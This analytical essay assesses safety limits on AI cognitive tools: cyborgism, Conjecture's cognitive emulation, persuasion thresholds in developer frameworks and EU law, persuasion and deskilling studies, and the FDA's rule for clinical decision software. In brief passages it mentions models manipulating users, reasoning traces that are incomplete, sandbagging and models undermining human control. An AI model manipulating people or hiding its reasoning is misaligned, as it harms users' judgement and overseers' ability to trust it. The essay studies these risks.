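It might also lead to the agents they wanted to avoid, because most ways of making a tool more useful also make it more independent. Their example is a missile. An engineer can improve its shape and the way people aim it, but at some point the easiest improvement is to let the missile steer itself. Similarly, a record of how people steer a model would be good training data for a model that steers itself.

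Finally, researchers trying to make AI more powerful could use the same tools. Kees and Janus considered this the weakest part of the plan. They could keep the tools private, but they expected this to become harder as the tools improved, and said they would have to be willing to shut the project down.

### Whether the person is the only one steering

The safety argument depends on the claim in *Cyborgism* that "the human is the only one steering". One commenter supported the proposal but thought this claim was false as stated, because the model also affects the direction of the work each time it writes.

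A rough calculation shows how much the model contributes. An early version of Janus's software showed up to a dozen continuations at once. Choosing one of 12 equally likely continuations takes log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits of information. If each continuation is 100 tokens long and has a log-perplexity of 0.76, as OpenAI's test code did for its model, it contains 100 × 0.76 / ln 2, or about 110 bits. The person's choice then accounts for about 3% of the information, and the rest comes from the model's learned patterns and from chance.

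That 3% can still determine the most important parts of a text. One choice between two conclusions may matter more than all the wording around it, and over hundreds of choices a person can steer a text almost anywhere. If the other 97% serves no goal, only the person is directing the text toward one, though the model still influences it heavily. But if the model acquired goals in training, all 12 continuations may be biased in the same direction, and the person can't choose one that the model never offers.

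A model can also narrow the choice without having any goals. Kees and Janus thought researchers could do without much of the training companies use to stop models from writing offensive things. Another commenter replied that a model that assumes doctors are men and nurses are women has a false picture of the world, which is also a defect in a research tool.

A third commenter objected that nobody knows how to tell whether a person still controls the cyborg they have become part of. A defender of the proposal agreed that this was critical, and said that keeping people fully in control was the whole point. Others described losing any sense of a barrier between their own thoughts and the generated text. Janus had felt this too, and had designed the software to encourage it. Janus found that seeing many continuations side by side made each one seem more arbitrary and so less gripping, but was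 still affected by passages that felt true.

These replies amount to conceding most of the objection. A person who can't tell their own thoughts from the model's will have trouble noticing that the model is leading them. *Cyborgism* itself acknowledges a significant risk of building systems in which the person is not the source of agency, and lists a formal account of agency among the work still to do.

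### Cognitive emulation and bounded systems

Connor Leahy, who coined the word "cyborgism", co-founded the London start-up Conjecture. Its *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) proposes a different way to keep AI safe. Developers would build systems that solve problems by the same steps as people, which would let the developers understand each step and know the systems' limits in advance. Conjecture wants systems that are "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess".

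Conjecture uses "Magic" to mean any computation that works without anyone knowing why, which includes most of what happens inside a language model. It accepts that a useful system will need some Magic. The system's developers would use as little as possible and keep track of where it is, much as programmers in Rust must mark code that lacks the language's usual safety guarantees. Conjecture also suggests judging success by whether such a system could replace a person in any organisation that relies on people without greatly changing how the organisation behaves.

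A system is bounded, in this sense, if its builders know from its design what it can't do. For example, a programmer who writes a chess program that looks exactly three moves ahead knows before it has played a game that it will not calculate a trap five moves deep. By contrast, a neural network that has lost every game against strong players has only performed poorly in tests. It might win with more computing time, or against an unusual opening that no tester tried.

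A long run of failures limits a model's plausible success rate only for attempts like the ones the testers made. A bound would also cover attempts that nobody thought of, so it would give the inability argument the upper limit that elicitation can't provide.

Leahy and Alfour consider AI evaluations worse than the testing of even notoriously bad software. They retell a former employee's story about Oracle's database, whose code is so tangled that programmers run millions of tests after changing one line. Those programmers can still test one part of the code by itself, which developers can't do with a neural network. Training that improves one evaluation result also often worsens another.

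Even a proven bound might not be enough for a cognitive tool. A developer can prevent a writing assistant from sending emails by giving it no internet connection. But the assistant still shows text to a person, whom it might persuade to send an email, spend money or vote a certain way. To bound that as well, the developer would need to predict how people respond to the text.

Conjecture admits that its design would not prevent misuse. It also assumes that people could manage a system with human-level abilities because they have long experience of managing one another. A commenter disputed this, pointing out that companies run by people already behave dangerously, including some that say they care about AI safety. Laws and institutions also rely on people being slow and limited in number, while a company can run thousands of copies of a program at once.

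### What Conjecture withheld and what it has built

The February 2023 proposal gives few technical details, which Conjecture held back because other developers were racing to build systems as powerful and general as possible. Readers therefore largely had to trust that such bounds were achievable. In July, Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) described the design mainly by what it would avoid: ever larger models, autonomous agents, big black boxes, and training a whole system towards a goal by a process nobody understands. The design would combine small, specialised parts, with a person overseeing the work.

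Leahy and Alfour's roadmap of December 2024 is much more specific. It has five phases, and cognitive emulation is the last. For the first phase, Conjecture built Tactics, a platform on which programmers write short programs that call a language model for some of their steps. For the second, it designed a programming language called CTAC, which Leahy and Alfour describe as "an early proof of concept". CTAC's planned features include a command that stops a program and waits for a person if the recent steps seem to have gone wrong.

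In the third phase, developers would combine many small programs without losing track of what the whole can do. This phase is modeled on Voyager, a research system in which GPT-4 plays the computer game Minecraft by writing and reusing short programs. A person can read each program and see what the system has learned. But Voyager's collection soon became untidy, with program names like "mineFiveCoalOresV2", and Leahy and Alfour regard this disorder as the main problem to solve.

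The fourth phase comes closest to setting a real limit on a model's abilities. Leahy and Alfour imagine a language model that first learns patterns of language and reasoning without facts. Its developers would then add facts one at a time and check what the model inferred from each. A model that had never learned any virology would be safer than one that had learned it and refused to discuss it, provided that the first model couldn't infer the missing facts or look them up. Conjecture could not afford to train such a model and was studying smaller changes to existing ones.

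Conjecture's *Tactics* page calls the platform "the foundation of Cognitive Emulation". However, programs on Tactics call ordinary language models from several providers, so the steps that require the most thought still happen inside a black box. The surrounding code can control where a model's answers go, but not what the model can put in them. The roadmap describes no system whose limits Conjecture predicted and then confirmed. It also leaves explaining what human cognition is, and how to emulate it, to later work.

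### What each proposal limits

| | AI extenders | Cyborgism | Cognitive emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Independence: the system does not carry out tasks on its own | Agency: the model has no goals of its own | Unpredictability: the builders know the system's limits in advance |
| Whether the system may exceed human ability | Yes | Yes | No |
| A sign that the limit has failed | The user only approves the system's decisions | The model's suggestions keep pushing towards one end | The system does something its builders had ruled out |

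All three proposals aim for a tool that is useful for hard thinking but too weak to be dangerous. "Weak" means something different in each, and only cognitive emulation limits the system's capability. Kees and Janus expected cyborgs to become more useful as models improved. Hernández-Orallo and Vold expected extenders to give people unprecedented cognitive power and make their behaviour harder to predict. A capability threshold could therefore be a poor test of cyborgs or extenders. An extender might contain enough knowledge to cross a biological threshold but still do nothing until someone asked it a question.

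Limiting a tool's independence or agency makes sense if the main danger is a system that acts against people's wishes. These limits do much less to stop a person who wants to do harm, because that person supplies the goal and persistence that the tool lacks. To assess that risk, the developer would have to measure uplift, as with the biological thresholds, and could take little reassurance from the tool's inability to act alone.

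The two limits are also easy to remove. A short program can turn a model that only answers questions into a simple agent by feeding each answer back to the model and carrying out the suggested actions. A developer can look for this and block it if it runs the tool on its own computers, but not if it publishes the model's weights.

### The competitive cost of a limited tool

Even if limited tools are safer, people may abandon them for agents that do more. A commenter on *Cyborgism* based this objection on Amdahl's law, a rule about the speed of computers. If a tool takes over a share p of the work and does it instantly, the whole job becomes at most

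S = 1/(1 − p)

times faster, because the person still has to do the rest at the old speed. A tool that takes over half the work can at most double a person's speed, and one that takes over 90% can make them ten times as fast. An agent that left only 1% to the person could make the work 100 times faster. A company that kept to the limited tool would then produce a tenth as much as a rival that used the agent.

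The commenter doubted that cyborgism would speed up research by even 50%, which by Amdahl's law implies that the model could take over no more than a third of the work. The reply was that full automation would indeed win eventually, but that nobody yet knew how far people could get by steering. Another commenter noted that the law also limits the damage, because a cyborg with bad aims can't improve itself explosively while each step has to wait for a person.

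The simple calculation leaves out checking. If a person needs a fifth of the original time to check an agent's work, the agent makes them at most five times faster, which is worse than the tool that does 90% of the work. The tool's user may need to check less at the end because they have followed the work from the start. The objection is therefore strong where checking is quick, as with a program that can be tested automatically, but weaker for choosing a research question or judging a legal argument, where checking may take as long as doing the work.

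Another reason for doubt comes from ezyang (2026), who writes about coding agents. People may not ask an agent to work alone for a long time, even if it is capable of doing so. A good engineer knows a lot about a project that nobody has written down. An agent has to acquire this knowledge too, often no faster than a person can, since nobody can learn from a feature's release before it happens. Until agents have this knowledge, people may supervise them closely for practical reasons.

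These replies show that limited tools can last in some kinds of work, but not that developers will stop building agents. Conjecture admits that its approach is slower. It compares cognitive emulation to Deep Blue, the chess computer that took a great deal of specialised human work, and conventional AI development to AlphaZero, which was simpler in some ways and far stronger. The roadmap assumes that society will decide not to go straight for superintelligence, so cognitive emulation seems to need a rule that restricts the alternatives. Cyborgism requires less, because Kees and Janus wanted to get as much useful research as possible done before agents took over, and a temporary advantage would be enough for that.

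### Assumptions from 2023 that no longer hold

Kees and Janus described models that easily lost the thread of a long document. By 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, meaning that it succeeds half the time on tasks that take skilled humans that long. GPT-6.2 Astra completed AISI's Zero Energy range when given only a final objective. Models still behave inconsistently, but developers have largely given them the ability to pursue a goal through a long task. A research group can therefore no longer delay agents much by refusing to work on them.

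Using a base model, one without further training, also means giving up more than it once did. The user loses the gains from reasoning and other later training, which by Mowshowitz's reading account for most of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and the refusals that developers add at the same stage. The lack of refusals mattered little with GPT-3, which Kees and Janus could reasonably call "relatively benign", but it matters a great deal with a model that may be able to help a novice make a weapon.

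Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, so Conjecture's complaint that users can't see how a model reaches its answers is only partly true. The written reasoning can still be incomplete, as OpenAI found with Astra.

Hernández-Orallo and Vold advised developers in 2019 to be clear about whether they were building an autonomous system or one closely coupled to its user. That is harder when the same model can suggest the end of a sentence, discuss an argument, or work alone on a project for a day. The developer may not know in advance which of these a user will choose, and the user may switch between them within an hour. A limit on independence would then have to apply to each use of the model, for example through the permissions a product gives it.

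## Persuasion and loss of skill in people who use AI closely

Someone who uses a language model to write every letter and weigh every decision may gradually adopt its opinions, or lose the ability to write and decide without it. Both harms can occur without an attacker and are unlikely to kill thousands of people at once, so thresholds for cyberattacks or biological weapons will not cover them. A few developers have, or once had, thresholds for persuasion, which come closer to covering these harms.

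### OpenAI's four levels of persuasion

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked persuasion as a risk alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. OpenAI reasoned that strong persuasion is normally rare because it takes people a lot of work, whereas a model could produce persuasive content up to its own level of skill at almost no cost. It therefore graded each model by the kind of human persuasion the model could reproduce cheaply.

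| Level | What the model's persuasion is comparable to | What OpenAI expected to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Very little, since such articles are already common |
| Medium | Typical human writing, or a conversation with a randomly chosen person | Help for biased journalism, election campaigns and scams |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" | Dramatic effects on elections |
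| Critical | Nothing human: it could get almost anyone to act against their natural interest | A weapon for controlling states and extracting secrets |

At the time, OpenAI's rules allowed it to release a model only if it scored Medium or lower after safeguards, so a High rating for persuasion would have kept a model off the market. But the gap between Medium and High was very large. A model that out-argued a champion debater would be much more persuasive than a randomly chosen person, but nobody could say whether it met the High standard of a "country-wide change agent", because OpenAI did not define the term. OpenAI called its thresholds speculative.

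### Why OpenAI moved persuasion out

OpenAI removed the persuasion category in April 2025, saying that persuasion did not fit its new criteria for severe harm. It now deals with persuasion through its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, through limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and through investigations of misuse such as covert influence operations. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would put the limits on campaigning in its terms of service and watch for violations after release.

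These measures may prevent some harm, but they do not replace a threshold. An investigation starts only after people have used the model, and OpenAI describes the Model Spec as partly a target, without claiming that its models already meet it. According to Zvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a revised version includes "Facilitate human agency" as one of its five values. This value is more relevant to a person who thinks with a model every day than the old persuasion levels were, but OpenAI has not tied it to a test result that would stop a release.

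The same blogger, Zvi Mowshowitz, had objected to the change when OpenAI made it. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* he pointed out that persuasion was missing even from the new Research Categories, a list of abilities that OpenAI wanted to study but could not yet track. The complaint is fair, because OpenAI could have kept studying persuasion there without delaying any model, and it listed sandbagging despite having no mature test for it. Because of the change, no persuasion level applied when OpenAI rated Astra in September 2026.

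### Google DeepMind's threshold

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). The current version, in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), covers a model manipulative enough to "systematically and substantially" change what people think and do as they use it in certain high-stakes contexts. The effect must be large enough that one could reasonably expect it to add to severe harm. Google gives no figure for "substantially" and does not list the contexts. It calls the level exploratory and warns that it may change substantially.

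Google considers a model acceptable to develop and deploy if it reaches none of the capability levels in Google's framework, because such a model "should not possess the capabilities" to contribute much to the harms in question. This inability argument covers only harms as large as those the levels describe. In April 2026 Google added lower levels for significant but less than severe harm. So far these cover weapons and models that might undermine human control, but not manipulation. A model could therefore make millions of people slightly more credulous without reaching any level in the framework.

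Google recommends only moderately strict protection of the weights of a manipulative model, partly because the harm would come slowly and society could defend itself. Slow harm gives people time to respond, provided somebody is measuring it. A Google DeepMind representative said the company had developed a new set of evaluations that included human participants, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). In the study that Google DeepMind (2026) described the following March, researchers randomly assigned people to a comparison group without AI, a model with explicit instructions to steer them, or a model without explicit instructions. They measured people's attitudes before and after, what people did, how often the model tried to manipulate them, and how well it succeeded. How often a model tries matters more than how well it succeeds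 for an everyday tool, since its owner has not asked it to manipulate anyone.

In METR's comparison of twelve policies, NVIDIA's is the only other one that lists persuasion as a separate risk, and it has no capability thresholds. Meta treats automated long-running scams as a cyber threat. xAI accepts a model for release if it lies less than half the time on a benchmark that pressures it to lie. This limit is easy to check, but it would allow a model that lied in 49% of cases.

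### What European law prohibits

The European code of practice for general-purpose AI names manipulation as one of four systemic risks that signatories must assess. As quoted by METR, the code defines this risk as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. OpenAI has signed the code, so it must define measurable risk tiers for manipulation in Europe, even though its own framework does not cover it.

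The AI Act also bans some manipulation outright. Since 2 February 2025, nobody in the European Union may sell or use an AI system that employs certain subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the techniques appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, materially distort their behaviour, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The distortion can be the aim or just the effect. A second ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. For this ban, the Act's recitals mention harms that accumulate over time. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

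Neither ban depends on training compute or capability, so a crude chatbot that tricks lonely people out of their savings breaks the law just as a frontier model would. Violations are difficult to prove because a regulator has to identify the technique, the distorted decision and the harm, which is easier for a scam than for an assistant that has nudged someone's opinions for a year. Honest argument remains legal however effective it is. The bans also do not cover loss of skill, because a person who can no longer write without help has not been manipulated into any particular decision.

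### AI systems against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first appeared June 2026) is the best measurement of how persuasive models have become. It covers four preregistered experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 participants as targets of persuasion and 18,978 conversations. The UK AI Security Institute funded the work and employs several of the researchers.

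In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI system or a person, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants which it was. Half the conversations lasted longer than 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral. Participants who discussed the policy with an AI system changed their ratings by about 13 points more than the control group did.

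| Human persuaders | Number | Experience or preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | Best performers in a tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Typically about 10,000 conversations in their careers | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
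| Elite debaters | 56 | Semi-finalists or better at major competitions, with about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the ten policy positions themselves. All but the random laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000. None of the 275 individuals in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI average. Among people who initially opposed a position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to someone from one of the human groups.

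Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to close the gap by coaching the debaters and by limiting the speed and length of the AI's replies. They gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The debaters made about 50% more factual claims than before, but their improvement of 1.0 point was not statistically significant, and the AI still led by 4.1 points. The AI ordinarily replied within a second with about 294 words, whereas a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

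The slower AI also made fewer claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Across the human and AI groups, the number of checkable claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. When more of the claims were false, people were barely more likely to feel that their partner had made things up. This is worrying in a tool that people consult for facts, because it persuades them by making many claims and they can't tell which are true.

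A fourth experiment measured people's actions. After talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, they could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The firm had raised money for the charity for over seven years. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects faded. In September 2026 the researchers recontacted the participants, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments responded, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

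The comparison favours AI in some respects. It took place entirely in text between strangers, while canvassers mostly work in person. A friend or a family doctor might also persuade better than any of these experts. The human persuaders could not paste in prepared answers. Participants were paid to stay in the conversation, which voters are not. The models were also instructed to persuade, unlike a writing assistant, although Hackenburg and colleagues cite other work in which chatbots shifted political views without being told to.

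On the persuasion scale in OpenAI's 2023 framework, these models are clearly above Medium, which is set at the persuasiveness of a random person. They are nowhere near Critical, because half of the opponents were not convinced even of an ordinary policy position. It is impossible to say whether they reach High, which is set at the level of a national campaigner, because a campaigner's work is so unlike one conversation with a stranger. If the framework had still applied, OpenAI would have had to settle that question before releasing such a model.

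### Learning less with a tool

Persuasion changes a person's beliefs. Researchers have to take a tool away and test the person alone to find out whether it has changed their abilities. The same test would identify an AI extender.

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested how practising with AI affects pupils' later work without it, in a study of nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school (*PNAS*, 2025). They randomly assigned classes to practise mathematics with only their books and notes, with a plain chat interface to GPT-4, or with a tutor version of GPT-4 that gave hints instead of answers. All the pupils then sat an exam without help. During practice, the plain GPT-4 group scored 48% higher than the books-only group, and the tutor group scored 127% higher. In the exam, the plain GPT-4 group scored 17% lower than the books-only group, while the tutor group scored about the same as the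 books-only group.

Both versions ran on the same model, so the difference must come from how the researchers set them up. The tutor not only gave hints but also had the correct solutions and common mistakes in its instructions, whereas plain GPT-4 often got the problems wrong. The exam came right after the practice session, so the trial measures how much pupils learned that day, not whether they lost a skill they already had.

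A randomised trial from January 2026 gave a similar result for adults. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, working with Anthropic, asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a software library that was new to them. Those given an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one, and they did not finish the tasks significantly faster. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things scored better than those who had it write the code, but they had chosen how to use it, so they may have been more interested in learning. The sample is small, though Anthropic sells coding assistants and so had little reason to want this result.

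There is also good evidence that AI tools can improve learning. Gregory Kestin and colleagues at Harvard compared an actively taught physics class with an AI tutor they had built to take students through one step at a time. They reported in 2025 that their 194 students learned more than twice as much from the tutor, in less time. Taken with the Turkish trial, this suggests that whether a tool reduces learning depends on whether it lets people skip the part of the work that teaches them something.

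### Experienced doctors after AI assistance

The most cited evidence that people can lose an established skill is a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced an AI system that highlights possible growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the system was introduced and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

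The 19 doctors were experienced, each having done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and the skill in question saves lives. But the study was observational, and the centres carried out many more colonoscopies in the second period, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over years. The doctors may have kept the skill but got used to looking less carefully, which would matter just as much to patients but might be easier to reverse. A trial could separate these explanations by randomly assigning doctors to months with or without AI, then testing them all without it.

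### Accepting wrong advice

People can also do worse while they are using the tool, if they follow it when it is wrong. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 27 radiologists, who rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. In the main part of the experiment, the suggestion was wrong for 12 of the 40 images.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
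|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves, so the "AI" had no ability. It did harm because the radiologists trusted it. The setting was artificial and the group was small, but the differences are too large to attribute to chance, and experience only partly protected even the best readers.

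Based on these figures, if inexperienced radiologists kept trusting a tool to the same degree, they would be right an estimated 62% of the time with a tool that is 70% accurate and 74% of the time with one that is 90% accurate. On this reasoning, the more accurate tool does less harm, so limiting its ability would increase the harm.

People may trust a better tool more, however, and so check it less. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge job applications and randomly varied the quality of the AI recommendations they received. Recruiters with the better AI put in less effort and judged less accurately than those with the worse one. Greater accuracy therefore helps only if it outweighs the loss of attention, and this has to be measured for each tool and kind of user.

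### Whether a limit on capability would help

Several of these studies keep the model the same and change how it is deployed. GPT-4 reduced learning as a plain chatbot but not as a tutor. The AI systems in the persuasion study lost nearly a third of their effect when they had to write at human speed. If the same model can be harmful or fairly harmless depending on the product around it, a threshold based on the model's capabilities will treat both products the same.

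How often people use a tool also matters. The shift from a single conversation was still 1.9 points after several months. Daily conversations with the same assistant might produce a much larger shift if the effects add up, or hardly more if they level off. Hackenburg and colleagues list this as an open question. Companies don't account for frequency of use in their thresholds, because testers measure a model in a few sessions.

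Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, go further and argue that constraining the AI system alone cannot ensure safety, since the person and the system form one unit. They think delegation is harmless in itself, as it was with writing and calculators, but that handing over judgement without any structure is dangerous. They want tools to justify their answers, signal uncertainty and draw on varied sources. They present no new data, though the Turkish trial fits their argument fairly well. They suggest measuring how far a person's conclusions differ from the AI's suggestions, but a user who stubbornly rejected good advice would score well on this measure. Testers would have to count disagreement separately for right and wrong suggestions, as Dratsch and colleagues did.

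Persuasion is a stronger reason for a capability limit than loss of skill. In a 2025 study in *Science* of nearly 77,000 people and 19 models, Hackenburg and colleagues found that models trained with ten times as much compute were about 1.6 points more persuasive. A limit on general capability would therefore make tools somewhat less persuasive. For example, a tool that wrote at the level of GPT-2 would not beat a champion debater.

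But the same study found larger gains from other sources. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its persuasive effect by up to 51%, and a good prompt raised it by up to 27%. With such training, a small open model with 8 billion parameters could match GPT-4o. So a developer could build a very persuasive system that stayed far below any threshold based on compute or perplexity. To catch it, somebody would have to measure how much the finished product persuades people.

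A persuasion threshold is therefore useful against large-scale, deliberate manipulation, because more capable models do make manipulators more effective. OpenAI's decision to drop its persuasion threshold looks worse now than it did in April 2025, because researchers have since shown that they can measure models' ability to persuade and that it exceeds expert level in text. There is no comparable evidence that keeping a model weak protects the skill or judgement of the people who rely on it. The trials of tutoring and medical advice suggest that these depend on how a product divides the work between the user and the model, and on how well users can tell when the model is wrong.

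## Setting a threshold for a cognitive tool: the US rule on medical advice software and a worked example

How much a tool harms its user's judgement depends partly on whether the user can tell when it is wrong. US law uses a similar idea to decide which medical software to regulate. In December 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device, provided the clinician can check the advice. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, explains how it applies the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). It revised this guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a minor correction on 29 January.

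### The four conditions

Software is exempt only if it meets all four of these conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as the trace of a heartbeat.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or published studies.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
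- It enables the professional to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

Software that fails any condition is a device, and its maker may need FDA clearance or approval before selling it. The health secretary can also remove the exemption from software that is reasonably likely to have serious health consequences.

The last condition matters most for cognitive tools. FDA recommends that developers meet it by explaining in plain language who the software is for, what information it uses, how they built it and how well it performed in studies. The software should also point out anything missing from a patient's record. FDA is concerned about automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. A clinician may follow wrong advice, or fail to act because the software did not prompt them.

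Automation bias gets worse when people are in a hurry, so the FDA does not exempt software for urgent decisions. It does not intend to enforce the device rules against a program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. But it would regulate the same program if it predicted the risk over the next 24 hours, because the clinician would have too little time to check the prediction.

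### A product on each side of the line

The FDA illustrates the review condition with two similar hypothetical programs, one that ranks approved cancer drugs and one that ranks authorised treatments for depression. Both rank them by patient outcomes in a database of clinical studies, matched to the patient's diagnosis and demographic details. Both are for clinicians with enough time and training to assess the studies.

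The cancer program gives the clinician the full report of each study and a summary of how strong it is. It also identifies the studies that best match the patient and lists the warnings for each drug. The depression program leaves out the full reports, the best-matching studies and the warnings. FDA would exempt the cancer program and regulate the depression program.

The maker of the depression program could probably get it exempted by supplying the missing information, without changing its recommendations. The threshold therefore depends little on how capable the software is. A mediocre program that gives the reasons for its recommendations could be exempt, even though a very accurate one without them would be a device. The intended user also matters, because any program that gives such advice to patients instead of clinicians is a device.

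Language models are a harder case. An FDA official said at a town hall in March that software built on a language model may be exempt if it sufficiently enables independent review (transcript of *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026). But a language model can list studies that support its advice even if it didn't use them to reach that advice. A clinician can still check whether those studies justify the treatment, but can't assume the model has also listed the studies that count against the treatment.

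### Criticisms of the rule

Critics of the 2022 version of the guidance, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that FDA had added conditions with no clear basis in the statute and so held back useful software, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The new version is more lenient in places. FDA still considers a program that gives only one recommendation to be directing the clinician instead of offering options, but it will not enforce the device rules if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions.

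FDA made these changes without asking for public comment. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call this unusual for revisions that were more than minor.

A larger weakness is that software can meet the review condition without any evidence that clinicians review the advice. A doctor could have links to every study and never open one. FDA accepts that some developers may need to test this with users, but at the town hall it had no specific recommendation on what kind of test would be enough.

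Regulated devices often lack this evidence too. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* reports on a study of all 1,357 AI devices that FDA had cleared by 5 December 2025. The researchers could link only 34 to registered prospective trials, and only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Under the usual clearance procedure, a maker has to show only that its device is substantially equivalent to an existing one.

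A rule with only two categories also fits some software badly. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. He thinks the law should neither treat these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated.

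FDA is considering a more graduated approach for devices that use generative AI. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that a discussion paper of 18 August suggests assessing a device by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. FDA might also evaluate these devices in a way similar to physician credentialing. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* explains that the paper creates no new requirements and that formal guidance is still to come.

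The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the new policy's two scales but wants FDA to keep exempt software out of its definition of a device (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). Provider groups want developers to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, 2026). The providers are right about faults that only extensive testing would reveal. But if clinicians can't be expected to find a program's mistakes, it is hard to justify exempting the program on the grounds that they can find them.

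### Testing the person and the tool together

A developer can find out whether users catch a tool's mistakes by testing a person and the tool together, as a human-AI pair. Testing the tool alone can be misleading, because the same tool may help one person and hinder another.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The table gives the average difference in performance in standard deviations, so a positive number means the human-AI pairs did better.

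| Comparison | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Pairs against people alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) |
| Pairs against the better of person or AI alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) |
| The same, when people had to choose between fixed options | −0.27 (−0.44 to −0.10) |
| The same, when people had to create something | 0.19 (−0.09 to 0.48) |
| The same, when the person alone was better than the AI | 0.46 (0.28 to 0.66) |
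| The same, when the AI alone was better than the person | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but on average these pairs did worse than the better of the two working alone. When the person alone was better than the AI alone, the pair did better than either. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

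In one experiment they describe, for example, people used an AI system that was 73% accurate at detecting fake hotel reviews and another that was 73% accurate at identifying birds. Alone, people got 55% of the reviews and 81% of the birds right. With the AI, they got 69% and 90%. A tester who looked only at the AI systems would have rated them the same, but people using the AI did worse than the AI alone on reviews and much better than it on birds.

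Vaccaro and colleagues also found that giving people an explanation of the AI's advice made no significant difference. This weakens the case for the FDA's review condition, which assumes that clinicians who can see the reasons will rely on their own judgement. Many of the experiments used crowdworkers or students, who might make less use of a clinical study than a specialist would, so the finding doesn't refute the rule. Even so, a developer shouldn't assume an explanation works without testing it.

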